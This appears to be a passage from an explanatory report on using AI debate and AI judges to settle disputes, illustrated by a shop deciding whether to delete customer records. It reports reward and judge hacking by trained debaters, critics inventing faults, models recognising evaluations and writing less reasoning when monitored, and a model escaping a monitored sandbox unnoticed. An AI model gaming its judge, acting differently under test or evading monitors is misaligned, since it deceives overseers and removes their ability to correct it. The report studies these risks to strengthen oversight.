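In February 2026, three months before that study, Elasky and Nakasako, who also co-wrote it, had reported nearly the opposite. They had two copies of GPT-5-mini each write a program for the same task, with the weaker GPT-5-nano as judge. The judge could endorse both programs, one of them or neither. It endorsed 30% of the wrong programs when it saw only the programs, 39% when each copy also argued for its own program without hearing the other, and 90% when the two copies debated.

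Most of the damage came from tasks on which both programs were wrong. On those tasks, the judge was right 62% of the time after consultancy and 11% after debate. Elasky and Nakasako think a judge who watches two confident rivals answer each other's objections concludes that one of them must be right. Debate changed 21% of the verdicts the judge reached from the programs alone, and 76% of those changes were for the worse.

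The second AI had a different role in each experiment. In February it defended a program of its own, so both programs in a dispute could be wrong. In May it only assessed the first AI's work, and the judge had just one solution to accept or reject.

The change of format can't be the whole explanation, because the February experiment also tried a single author with a critic. In eight comparisons using that format, debate beat consultancy once. The judges were small models, GPT-5-nano and Qwen3-4B, and Qwen3-4B again failed to benefit in May. The tasks also changed. Most likely, a weak judge gains little from debate in any format and two rival answers make matters worse, but nobody has run a controlled comparison to test this.

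The shop could easily face the same situation, for instance when both sub-agents misdiagnose a failed restoration. The AI judge must be able to answer "neither", but the February result shows that having the option isn't enough. Before relying on the judge, the shop should test it on past disputes in which both sides were wrong.

### Advocates of unequal skill

An AI judge may also favour whichever side has the better advocate. *Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (Suttle and Lillis, 2026) tested this with 15 real appeals from the United States, England and Wales, and Ireland. At least one judge had dissented in every case, so competent lawyers could defend either result. Four AI models of differing skill wrote arguments for both sides. Across 24,000 trials, the researchers drew one argument for each side at random, always from different models, and had 20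 AI judges (some of them the same model with more or less time to reason) decide the case.

Because each advocate was equally likely to be on either side, a judge who paid attention only to the merits would let each advocate win half the time. Suttle and Lillis measure the departure from half with

p = |m₁ − m₂| / 2n

where m₁ and m₂ are the two advocates' wins and n is the number of trials between them. If one advocate wins 75 of 100 trials, p is 50/200, or 0.25.

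Averaged across the pairs of advocates, the stronger one won more than half the time with every judge, from 58% to 71%. When the strongest advocate faced the weakest, it won between 63% and just over 90% of the time.

These cases have no agreed right answer, so a judge that is persuaded by a good argument isn't necessarily making an error. A better advocate may have noticed a point that the other missed. To test this, Suttle and Lillis gave the advocates a summary of the arguments that lawyers had made in the real case. If the weaker advocates had been losing because they missed the best points, the summary should have narrowed the gap between them and the stronger ones, but for most judges it made little difference. That suggests the judges were responding at least partly to how well an advocate presented its points.

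A low score can also be a bad sign. Suttle and Lillis warn that some judges may be hard to sway only because they can't tell a strong argument from a weak one. The judge least affected by the mismatch between the strongest and weakest advocates was GPT-5-nano with almost no time to reason.

Human judges may be just as easy to sway. *Judge Dread?* (Suttle, 2026), an article for Irish lawyers, points out that nobody knows, because finding out would mean running the experiment on real judges. *Judge AI* (2026) compares a language model with human judges on a case where precedent pointed to an answer, and the model followed the law more accurately than the judges had. But a model can apply a clear rule strictly and still be easy to sway when no clear rule applies, as in the shop's dispute about privacy.

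If the privacy sub-agent runs on a better model than the compliance sub-agent, the shop may delete records for that reason alone. It can check by rerunning the debate with the models swapped. If the same model wins both times, the shop has a good reason to escalate the dispute.

### Training a model against a fixed judge

None of these experiments involved training the debaters. A model trained on a judge's verdicts, however, can learn which mistakes the judge makes. Earlier attempts to train debaters assigned them a side on reading-comprehension questions and did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. *Training Language Models to Win Debates With Self-Play Improves Judge Accuracy* (2024) reports that training debaters did make judges more accurate.

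The more realistic test is *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, published in August 2026 by a Google DeepMind team that again included Kenton. RLAIF is reinforcement learning from AI feedback, in which an AI judge supplies the reward. The team used competition mathematics, so that it could compare the judge's verdicts with the known answers, but it kept those answers out of the training. One round works like this:

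1. The generator, called Alice, reads a problem, reasons in private and writes a solution.
2. The critic, called Bob, reads the problem and the solution and writes a short critique.
3. A weaker model reads everything and decides whether Alice's final answer is correct. It gives eight separate verdicts on the same exchange.
4. Alice's reward is the share of verdicts in her favour, and Bob's is the remainder. If six of the eight favour Alice, she gets 0.75 and Bob gets 0.25. The two rewards always add up to 1, which makes the game constant-sum.
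5. Training adjusts the model to earn more reward. A single model plays both Alice and Bob, so it learns from both roles.

The judge does not change during training. On its own, it solved 66.7% of the held-out test problems. The model in training started slightly below that and soon overtook the judge, as a new model would if its developer used the previous generation to judge it.

For comparison, the team trained one model in the same way without Bob, and another with a program that checked each answer against the correct one. On the problems set aside for testing, Alice's accuracy peaked at 74.7% with debate, 72.6% without it and 77.3% with the answer checker. If the answer checker marks the best that this training could achieve, debate recovered

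(74.7 − 72.6) / (77.3 − 72.6) = 2.1 / 4.7 ≈ 45%

of what the model lost by learning from a fallible judge. The percentage sounds more impressive than the two points behind it, and it is sensitive to the ceiling, which comes from a single training run. If the answer checker had peaked at 76%, the same two points would have recovered 62% of the gap.

### Why a stable judge matters more than the peak

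The bigger difference came after Alice's accuracy peaked. Without Bob, her accuracy fell while the judge's rewards kept rising, but with Bob it stayed near its peak.

The team tracked the judge with the Matthews correlation coefficient, or MCC, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one whose verdicts have no connection with the truth:

MCC = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)]

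TP is the number of right solutions the judge accepts, FP is the number of wrong solutions it accepts, TN is the number of wrong solutions it rejects, and FN is the number of right solutions it rejects. In this invented example, Alice writes 1,000 solutions, of which 700 are right, and later learns to fool the judge without getting better at mathematics.

| | Early in training | Later |
|---|---|---|
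| Right solutions accepted | 640 of 700 | 690 of 700 |
| Wrong solutions accepted | 60 of 300 | 240 of 300 |
| Alice's average reward | 0.70 | 0.93 |
| Alice's accuracy | 70% | 70% |
| Judge's MCC | 0.71 | 0.33 |

A developer who uses a judge normally has no answer key, since they would otherwise use the answers instead. They see only the row for average reward, and conclude that training is going very well. The 72.6% peak without debate is therefore higher than a developer could expect to get in practice, because they would need the answer key to know when to stop training. With debate, it matters much less when they stop.

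In the training without Bob, Alice turned almost completely to judge hacking, writing text meant to influence the judge rather than solve the problem. One such tactic appeared in about 90% of solutions before training was a third complete. The judge's written evaluations shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A developer could notice this warning sign without knowing the correct answers.

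When the team trained on only a fifth of the problems, judge hacking began sooner and carried over to new problems more easily than mathematical ability did. This is probably because a model can exploit the same weakness in the judge on every problem, while each kind of problem requires different mathematics.

Two other defences led to faster hacking than having no defence: showing the judge two solutions and asking for the better one, and making Alice set out her work in short numbered steps. The numbered steps also lowered her peak accuracy.

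### Why the critiques needed a word limit

Bob can hack the judge too. In early trials without a length limit, Bob's critiques grew longer and longer, and because the judge tended to trust longer text, Bob was soon winning on almost every problem. The team reports that accuracy then collapsed, presumably because Alice learns very little from a reward that hardly depends on whether a solution is right.

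Bob also has the advantage of going second and can tailor a critique to a finished solution, while Alice has to write a solution that will survive any critique. The team therefore capped critiques at 50, 100 or 150 words, depending on the run, and deducted reward in proportion to the excess. All three limits worked. But 150 words may be too few to explain a subtle flaw, so the limit also blocks some good critiques. The team thinks judge hacking is the default result of debate training unless something restrains the players.

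Even with the limits, Bob rarely confirmed correct solutions by the end of training. The usual instructions told Bob to be an honest broker and confirm them, and early in training Bob often did. The later critiques mixed real gaps in the reasoning with quibbles and emphatic language. A second version of the instructions, which told Bob to argue against the solution, led to the same behaviour. A shop that tells its sub-agents to be honest but rewards them for winning should expect them to follow the reward over the instructions.

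That can also help the developer. When the team instructed Alice to give wrong answers, training overrode the instruction, and her accuracy nearly reached the usual peak. This is a mild test, because an instruction is easier to unlearn than a goal acquired in training.

Rebuttals made no difference with the normal judge, but with a weakened judge they mattered more than in the experiments by Elasky and colleagues. The team weakened the judge by removing its private reasoning and limiting its written evaluation to fewer than 50 words. Bob then began to invent faults, and the judge often believed them. Letting Alice reply brought her accuracy nearly back to its level with the normal judge.

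### A better generator and a worse judge

*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares its results with those of Wells and colleagues (2026), who also trained a generator and a critic on mathematics with a weaker AI as the judge. Their generator became more accurate, but their critic learned to win with harsh, unfounded critiques, and the judge increasingly rejected correct solutions.

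The Google DeepMind team attributes the difference mainly to the difficulty of the problems. Wells and colleagues trained a model that could already solve most of their problems, so they had to handicap it by limiting how long it could reason. A critic facing mostly correct solutions has few real mistakes to find, and can raise its reward only by persuading the judge of false ones. That explanation is plausible but untested, and the two experiments also used different models and rules.

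The generator improved while the judge got worse. This is possible because a judge that is too harsh can still provide a useful training signal if it accepts right solutions more often than wrong ones. If it accepts 30% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones, Alice still gets more reward on average by being right.

In *Debate with self-play best-of-N optimization* (2026), the research group Arcadia Alignment studied these effects without the expense of training a model. The researchers generated 50 solutions to each problem and 50 critiques of each solution, then calculated what would happen if each side used the best of several drafts. On programming problems, choosing the solution the judge liked best lowered accuracy. Adding a critic reversed the drop, but choosing the critic's most damaging drafts brought no clear further gain.

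Arcadia Alignment's result conflicts with the Google DeepMind team's early trials, in which a critic that did not train alongside Alice gave no benefit. Arcadia's main experiment used only 28 problems, and choosing among drafts can't produce a trick that no draft contains. A fixed critic may be enough against a generator that has barely begun to exploit the judge, but fail against one that has trained for longer.

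### When the system acts on the verdict

The Google DeepMind team keeps only Alice's first answer when it deploys the model. *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF* compares Bob to a defence attorney who argues as hard as possible whatever the truth, and the team doesn't mind if Bob lies as long as Alice learns to be right. A debate-based runtime needs stricter standards because it acts on the verdict. In the example above, a judge that accepts 30% of right solutions and 5% of wrong ones can still train a good generator, but in the shop it would block 70% of the actions that should go ahead.

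When a runtime also uses its verdicts as training rewards, the sub-agents learn what works on the shop's judge, and the shop acts on the results before anyone has checked them. The shop could instead train the sub-agents on copies of old disputes and keep live verdicts out of the rewards. It should also keep some disputes with known answers out of training and use them to test the judge as the sub-agents change. If the judge starts to accept more false claims about backups, or to reject more true ones, the shop can stop before a permanent deletion depends on the judge's verdict.

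No such test exists for the dispute about privacy. All the training results come from problems with a checkable final answer. The Google DeepMind team expects that without such an answer, an AI judge may find it much harder to tell a sound argument from a merely persuasive one. The shop could still measure whether its judge's verdicts drift away from those of its manager or its former customers, but the drift alone wouldn't show whether the sub-agents had found better arguments or had only become better at persuading the judge.

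## What is lost as AI judges replace human ones

An AI judge could decide disputes as well as the shop's manager at first and still leave the shop worse off a few years later. People who hand their disputes over to an AI give fewer verdicts, get less practice and have less reason to read the cases that still reach them. Researchers have measured some of these losses, but others are inferred from argument or simple arithmetic, because nobody appears to have followed a debate-based runtime through several generations of judges.

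### Fewer human verdicts to correct the judge

Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues point out in *AI alignment is a human problem* that training an AI system depends on human judgement at every stage, from choosing the data to supervising the finished system. While the shop's manager decides disputes, the shop collects examples of that judgement in the course of ordinary work. It stops collecting them once an AI judge takes over. When the shop later wants a newer judge, the easiest training material to get is the old judge's verdicts.

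Suppose each new judge flips 5% of its predecessor's yes-or-no verdicts, and the flips are independent. A verdict still matches the original human standard if it has flipped an even number of times, so agreement with that standard after n steps is

(1 + 0.9ⁿ) / 2

| Steps away from the human verdicts | Agreement with the previous standard | Agreement with the original human verdicts |
|---|---|---|
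| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 2 | 95% | 90.5% |
| 5 | 95% | 79.5% |
| 10 | 95% | 67.4% |

Someone who compares each judge only with the one before it will find 95% agreement every time. But after five steps, about one verdict in five differs from what people originally decided, and with enough steps agreement with the original verdicts approaches 50%, the same as tossing a coin.

Real mistakes are unlikely to be so balanced. Suppose people originally chose deletion in half of the shop's disputes, and each new judge changes 10% of the remaining "keep" verdicts to "delete" but never changes "delete" to "keep". After five steps, agreement with the original verdicts is again 79.5%, but the shop now deletes in 70.5% of disputes instead of 50%. The shop should therefore track the direction of the changes as well as their number.

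These error rates are invented, and a newer judge could also correct its predecessor's mistakes. Either way, the shop can catch such errors by comparing every new judge directly with people on, say, 300 disputes that it keeps out of training. If the true rate of disagreement is 5%, the rate measured on 300 disputes will usually be within about 2.5 percentage points of it. At five minutes per dispute, the comparison takes only 25 hours of human work for each new judge.

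### Old values fixed in place

Those 300 human verdicts will become outdated. If the shop goes on testing its judges against what people thought in 2026, it may reject a judge that reflects what they think in 2031. For example, a serious leak at another retailer could make former customers care more about privacy. A manager would hear the news and might start ruling differently, but an AI judge may not change until somebody retrains it or rewrites its rules.

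In *Without Fear or Favour*, the English judge Victoria Sharp (2026) raises a similar worry about courts, where a model trained on historic legal material may reproduce historic inequities. Like the worry about the shop, this is a warning about what could happen.

The shop can guard against both kinds of failure by asking people to judge some old disputes again each year, without showing them the earlier verdicts. With only two possible verdicts, there are four outcomes.

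| | AI judge still gives the old verdict | AI judge now gives the opposite verdict |
|---|---|---|
| People still give the old verdict | Nothing has changed | The judge has drifted |
| People now give the opposite verdict | The judge is stuck on old values | The judge has moved with people |

The AI may also have changed people's minds, as it did in the experiments by Lyu and colleagues and by Teng and colleagues. Some of the people who judge the old disputes should therefore be people who haven't been reading the AI judge's reasons. Otherwise, the shop could mistake the judge's influence for a change in public values.

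### Errors that the judge and the debaters share

Debate exposes a mistake only if a participant can recognise it. Suppose both sub-agents and the judge come from related models, and all three have learned that a log entry reading "backup complete" means the shop can restore the data. The privacy sub-agent cites the entry, the compliance sub-agent looks for a better objection elsewhere, and the judge accepts it. A person who once lost a week's work to an unreadable backup might have questioned the entry. Replacing that person with an AI judge may remove the only participant whose experience differs from the others'.

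*SLMJury* measured such shared errors among AI judges, but it is still disputed how much these errors harm a debate between related models in a deployed system.

The shop can test the judge and the compliance sub-agent on old disputes with known answers to see how often both are wrong on the same ones. If each misjudges 80 of 1,000 and their mistakes are unrelated, both should be wrong on about six. If both are wrong on 50, the compliance sub-agent will miss most of the judge's mistakes. The shop should then replace one of them with a model from another developer and repeat the test, since models from different developers can still make the same mistakes. Restoring the backup is better still, because the outcome does not depend on any model's judgment.

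### How many verdicts an audit has to check

An audit sample is the main protection once an AI judge decides everything, and it has to be larger than one might expect. If a share q of verdicts is wrong and an auditor checks n at random, the chance of finding at least one error is

1 − (1 − q × s)ⁿ

where s is the share of errors that the auditor recognises on reading them. The table shows how many verdicts the auditor must check for a 95% chance of finding at least one, with five minutes for each.

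| Verdicts that are wrong | Errors the auditor recognises | Verdicts to check | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | All | 149 | About 12 hours |
| 2% | Half | 299 | About 25 hours |
| 0.1% | All | About 3,000 | About 250 hours |
| Any share | None | No number is enough | – |

At 1,000 disputes a day, an error rate of 0.1% means one wrong verdict a day. An auditor would have to read three days of disputes to be 95% sure of finding at least one error. The risk of missing an error may be reasonable for product descriptions but not for permanent deletions. If only ten of the day's disputes concern permanent deletion, the shop would do better to have a person check all ten before anything is deleted and to audit a random sample of the rest.

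The last row is the most troubling. An auditor who also accepts "backup complete" as conclusive will approve every verdict that relies on it, and so will a second AI model with the same false belief. A clean audit by either one is no evidence that such errors are absent, and a larger sample only makes people more confident. The shop needs auditors with different training, and it should sometimes have them test a claim instead of rereading the arguments for it.

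### Models that suspect a test

Audits may also become less informative as models get better at recognising them. In *Loss of Oversight* (May 2026), Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues drew on 25 expert interviews to assess how people's ability to audit, monitor and investigate AI systems was likely to change. By December 2026, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported in *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability* that many of the properties this oversight relies on were weakening, some faster than they had expected.

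UK AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026), which accompanied that second report, explains that developers commonly use one advanced model to monitor another. The monitor reads the agent's actions and the text in which the agent plans them. An AI judge has a similar job, and people who audit the judge depend on the same kinds of records.

*AI学会"心算"还能躲监控* (2026), a Chinese news summary from 凤凰网, reports that in 96% of runs in one pre-release test, Claude Mythos 5.2 considered whether it was being evaluated. It also reports that Google's Gemini 4 Argon wrote in its reasoning that the evaluator was reading its chain of thought, and that OpenAI found agents wrote noticeably less reasoning once they knew a monitor was present.

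A test can mislead if the judge suspects a test more often in planted disputes than in real ones and behaves differently when suspicious. Suppose a judge gets 1% of disputes wrong when it suspects a test and 5% wrong when it doesn't. If it suspects 96% of the planted disputes but only 20% of the real ones, its error rate will be about 1.2% on the planted disputes and 4.2% on the real ones. Suspicion alone doesn't spoil the test, because a judge that suspects 96% of all disputes, planted and real alike, can't use its suspicion to tell them apart.

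A planted dispute works as a test only if the judge takes it for a real one. The shop can avoid this problem by auditing a random sample of live disputes, drawn after the verdicts are in, when the judge can no longer change how it decided. But nobody knows the right answers to those disputes in advance. The shop therefore needs both tests, and a judge that does much better on planted disputes than on audited live ones should lose authority until someone can explain the difference.

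Planted disputes can be made more realistic. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested earlier models as research assistants in a simulated AI lab. When asked, the models could tell tests from real use, but not reliably in the most realistic set-up. This is a reason for the shop to build test disputes from real logs and messages with one fact changed, though newer models may be harder to fool.

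Reading the judge's reasoning may not reveal the difference either. According to 凤凰网, GPT-6 Astra could solve mathematics problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, and it did so without writing out any working. The previous best was about six minutes. Recent models were also better at leaving specified content out of their reasoning when told to, although they struggled to keep this up over tens of thousands of words, which is far more reasoning than a verdict in the shop needs. Writing about courts, Sharp likewise says that an explanation a model produces afterwards is not necessarily the reason for its original output.

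Monitors can also miss an agent's actions. UK AISI tested a pre-release version of Mythos 5.2 with its safeguards off. In the weakest simulated sandbox (a closed environment that limits what an agent can do), a monitor read only the agent's actions. Mythos 5.2 got past the limits without an alarm in 45% of the attempts it carried out, compared with less than 15% for earlier models. It refused in 64% of runs, so if each remaining run counts as one attempt, it escaped unnoticed in about 16% of all runs. The monitor caught nearly all the escapes that needed the most complicated actions.

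None of these tests involved an AI judge in a debate. They measure what models can do under test conditions, so the idea that an AI judge would deceive its auditors is an inference. But they are a good reason not to rely on planted tests alone when deciding whether people can stop reading live disputes.

### Skills that fade with disuse

The clearest measurement of lost skill comes from medicine. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk et al., 2025) studied colonoscopies that doctors performed without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced an AI tool for spotting growths in the bowel. Doctors found at least one adenoma, a growth that can turn into cancer, in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the tool was introduced and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after.

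The 19 doctors were experienced, so a decline within months is striking. But the researchers didn't assign patients at random, and the centres did 1,382 examinations after introducing the tool, including those done with AI, up from 795 before. Tiredness or a different mix of patients could explain part of the decline.

People who learn with AI may never acquire the skill. *Generative AI without guardrails can harm learning* (Bastani, Bastani and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised experiment with nearly a thousand high-school students in Turkey. Students who practised mathematics with an ordinary GPT-4 chat did 48% better on the practice problems than those without it, but 17% worse on a later exam without AI. A version that gave hints instead of answers largely avoided the harm to exam scores.

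Weighing two arguments is different from finding a growth or solving an equation, and nobody appears to have measured whether human judges of AI debates lose their skill in the same way. But the shop's arrangement creates the same conditions. Its AI judge handles the routine disputes and escalates the hard ones, so the manager misses the easy cases that would have taught them what a normal backup log looks like. The psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge described this problem in *Ironies of Automation* (1983), where she argued that automation leaves people the hardest parts of a job and takes away the practice they need to do them.

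The best countermeasure is for staff to regularly decide ordinary disputes without seeing the AI's verdict. If the manager and two colleagues each decide ten a week this way, they get practice and the shop gets 30 new human verdicts to check the AI judge against. New staff should do this before they work with the AI's recommendations.

### When approval becomes a formality

Keeping a person in the process doesn't help if that person approves everything. In Anthropic's test of Claude Code, most of the paid testers approved a clearly dangerous command. A manager who signs recommendations all day is in a similar position.

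An ineffective reviewer can be worse than none. In-Mind's article *Human oversight of AI* finds limited evidence that human oversight reduces the risks of AI but strong evidence that adding a person makes people more willing to accept an AI system. The shop's former customers and its owners might feel reassured that a manager signs every deletion, and the owners could then skip the restoration test.

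The shop can test whether the manager's review is real by planting recommendations that it knows to be wrong. The override rate alone is not enough, because a manager who overrules 2% of recommendations might be catching every error of a judge that is wrong 2% of the time, or might be rejecting the wrong 2%. If the manager signs 35 of 40 planted recommendations, the signature offers little protection, and the shop should send the manager far fewer cases or redesign the review.

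For permanent deletions, the shop could require two people to decide separately, before either sees the AI's verdict. Similarly, EU law requires at least two competent people to verify an identification made by certain biometric identification systems before anyone acts on it.

### Who answers for a wrong verdict

Suppose the AI judge rules for deletion, the manager signs, and the backup turns out to be unreadable. The manager can blame the judge's confident recommendation. The judge's developer can say that the shop wrote the rules and left out the restoration test. The shop can say the developer never warned it about this kind of mistake. Each account may be partly right, and nobody has a strong reason to prevent the next failure.

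The evidence for this risk is mostly legal analysis, not measurement. *Automation bias in the AI Act* finds that the EU's AI Act unevenly divides the duty to deal with over-reliance between the companies that provide AI systems and those that use them. It argues that the law's focus on providers does not adequately address design and context as causes of over-reliance. In the shop, the context would include the manager having only three minutes to review a recommendation that needs twenty.

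The shop can reduce the confusion by deciding in advance who is responsible for each decision. One named person should be responsible for the judge's written rules and another for approving deletions. Someone who doesn't share in the savings from automation should be able to suspend the judge. Each needs the time and access to do the job, because making a manager responsible for verdicts they have no practical way to question only determines who gets blamed.

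### From one decision to a whole society

Each of these losses makes the others harder to repair. A manager who has lost practice overrules the judge less often, which looks like evidence that the judge no longer needs a manager. *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) makes a related argument about whole societies. Economies and governments serve people partly because they depend on people as workers, taxpayers, officials and soldiers. As AI takes over those roles, institutions have less need to keep people content. People could gradually lose influence even if each replacement made sense by itself and no AI tried to seize power. Losses in one area can also speed up losses in others, for instance if companies that no longer need many workers use their wealth to shape the law.

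Human judges have this kind of influence when they refuse to apply a rule they find indefensible. If the shop's owners told the manager to rule for whichever side was cheaper, the manager could object, resign or tell the customers. An AI judge might object too, but the owners could replace it with one that didn't.

Kulveit and colleagues make an argument about the future and do not measure how fast people are losing influence. People could also keep much of their influence through votes, ownership and the law, and AI could help them use it. Not every human judge protects the people affected, either. The shop's former customers had little influence over the manager, and might do better under an AI judge whose rules they had helped to write. Their main concern is whether anyone can still change those rules once the shop no longer needs people to apply them.

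### The warning from the courts

Courts have already had to think about many of these problems, because their authority depends on who decides and on whether the losing side can challenge the result. Sharp, who heads a division of the High Court in England and Wales, warned in June 2026 of "a gradual drift" towards standardised prompts, summaries and risk scores, and finally standardised outcomes. Judges would still sign the decisions, but their independence could become a formality if courts relied on a few proprietary systems that outside companies updated invisibly.

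The worry arises even before an AI decides anything, because a summary that leaves out an awkward fact can shape the verdict of a judge who reasons well from what remains. In the shop, an AI that only summarises each debate for the manager could have as much effect as one that recommends a verdict. The manager can check for this by reading a random sample of debates in full and noting what the summaries omitted.

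The Crown Court had 80,203 open cases at the end of 2025, more than twice as many as in 2019, and Sharp thinks it would be irresponsible not to use AI for tasks such as transcription and scheduling. But she objects to using it in place of the judges, staff and courtrooms that justice requires. A shop under pressure to clear disputes is also tempted to replace human judges with AI, because it can count how many disputes were settled much more easily than it can tell how many were settled well.

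Other English judges differ on which decisions AI should make. In a May 2026 speech published by the Judiciary of England and Wales (2026), Geoffrey Vos accepted that a government might use AI to set someone's pension. But he argued that people should give up a human's final judicial decision, their last chance to assert their rights, only with fully informed consent, after a careful public debate and a change in the law. In another speech that August, he repeated that courts should resist autonomous decisions by machines without that consent. By contrast, the High Court judge Joanna Smith said there is "definitely scope" for AI to decide straightforward cases such as parking disputes, as Janes (2026) reports in *High Court Judge Says AI Could Be Used In Simple Cases*.

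These are experienced judges' views about what might go wrong, not findings about courts where it has. The shop is also in a weaker position than a court. English courts generally sit in public, give reasons and allow appeals, whereas the shop's sub-agents may argue about a former customer's records without the customer ever learning of it.

### What the law requires of human overseers

The EU's AI Act classes AI systems as high-risk if they help courts interpret facts and law or apply the law to a case. Systems for settling disputes outside court also count if the outcome has legal effects for the parties. The Act's explanatory text, as Mishcon de Reya reproduces it, allows AI to support judges but says that "the final decision-making must remain a human-driven activity".

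The European Commission gives examples of which judicial AI systems are high-risk. A system that drafts judgments, even in small claims, is high-risk because it influences the outcome. A system that only transcribes hearings is not, but it could become high-risk if it also selected the key arguments for the judge. That distinction supports Sharp's concern about summaries.

The main duty is in the European Commission's *Article 14*. The people who oversee a high-risk system must be able to understand its limits, stay aware of the tendency to over-rely on it, disregard, override or reverse its output, and stop it safely. These duties do not apply yet. The European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act* now gives 2 December 2027 for the category that includes courts. According to the National Law Review, an amendment postponed the date from 2 August 2026 and took effect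 six days before that original deadline.

Researchers doubt that individual judges can meet these duties. In *Judges-in-the-loop*, Banks (2026) examined judges' skills, motivations and biases, and concluded that judges who use such systems cannot oversee them alone. *From human-in-the-loop to institutional oversight* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, partly because judges may not fully control the systems in their courts, and proposes dedicated oversight bodies. A judge who sees one case at a time would struggle to notice that a system has become slightly harsher across thousands of cases. The shop's manager would have the same difficulty, so somebody else should look for patterns across all the verdicts.

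The shop's internal dispute over old records probably falls outside the Act's rules for courts. In the United Kingdom, however, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 has safeguards for significant decisions based solely on automated processing. According to Sharp, people must receive information about the decision and be able to contest it, put their own case and obtain human intervention. Whether deleting a customer's purchase history counts as significant would depend on its effects. Even where the law doesn't require these safeguards, they would let customers report mistakes that the shop has missed.

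### The reply that people err and drift too

Human judges have most of these faults too. They get many debates wrong, and they tire, disagree and take shortcuts. Voudouris and colleagues say that human supervision is limited by biased judgement, contested values, limited attention, lack of expertise, and difficulty reasoning about what would have happened otherwise. A manager's standards can also drift over several years without anyone noticing. With an AI judge, the shop can at least save an exact copy and later run it and the current version on the same disputes.

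This is a strong argument against treating the human verdict as automatically right. It also means the fair comparison is between the AI judge and the tired, busy people who would actually do the work. If a tested AI judge gets 3% of backup disputes wrong and the shop's staff get 12% wrong, keeping the staff in charge to preserve their skills would harm customers.

The reply is weaker on how errors spread. Suppose ten managers share the shop's disputes, and a misleading phrase fools only one of them. A sub-agent that learns the phrase gains an advantage in a tenth of its disputes. If the phrase fools the AI judge, it works in all of them at once. The other managers might also notice their colleague's strange rulings, whereas copies of one AI judge would all agree.

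Some changes in human judgement are legitimate. When people come to care more about the privacy of former customers, the standard for verdicts on values changes too, and a judge that stays consistent with their earlier views is wrong. The case for keeping people involved is therefore stronger for value disputes than for technical ones.

### When to move forward and when to move back

An organization that wants to give its AI judge more authority should decide beforehand what evidence would justify doing so and what evidence would justify reversing the decision. Once staff have gone and the budget depends on automation, everyone has a reason to explain away bad results. The thresholds below are illustrative.

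| Check | Move to the next stage if | Move back if |
|---|---|---|
| Blind comparison: people and the AI judge decide the same 300 disputes separately | The judge agrees with people about as often as they agree with one another, and its disagreements don't favour one side | Agreement falls by more than five points, or its disagreements start to favour one side |
| Planted disputes with known answers, including some where both sides are wrong | The judge gets 59 out of 59 right | It repeats a mistake, or does much better on planted disputes than on live ones |
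| Appeals to a person who hasn't seen the AI's verdict | People affected know they can appeal, and the reviewer upholds nearly every verdict | The reviewer overturns a growing share |
| Power to reverse: the shop undoes verdicts and switches the judge off in a drill | Staff restore the records and handle disputes without it | The drill fails, or too few trained people remain |

The number 59 comes from the same arithmetic as the audit. A judge that was right only 95% of the time would have less than a 5% chance of getting 59 typical disputes right in a row. The test covers only the kinds of dispute in it, so passing a test on backup disputes would not qualify the judge to rule on privacy. Questions of value have to be tested mainly by the blind comparison, with former customers among the people who decide.

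Appeals can catch what auditors miss, because the person appealing may know something that neither the judge nor the auditor does. A customer might have an open complaint that never reached the shop's database. But people can't appeal a deletion they haven't heard about, so few appeals may only mean that few people know about the deletions. The shop should tell customers before it deletes anything and wait, perhaps for 30 days, while the records can still be recovered.

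Returning to human judges tends to get harder the longer the shop relies on an AI judge. If the shop has kept only one trained manager, switching the AI judge off would leave nearly all of its 1,000 daily disputes unread. The shop should therefore decide in advance that, without the AI judge, routine disputes will follow fixed rules, permanent deletions will stop, and the manager will read the few disputes that cannot wait. The shop would run more slowly and keep some old records longer than it should, but it could suspend a judge it no longer trusted.
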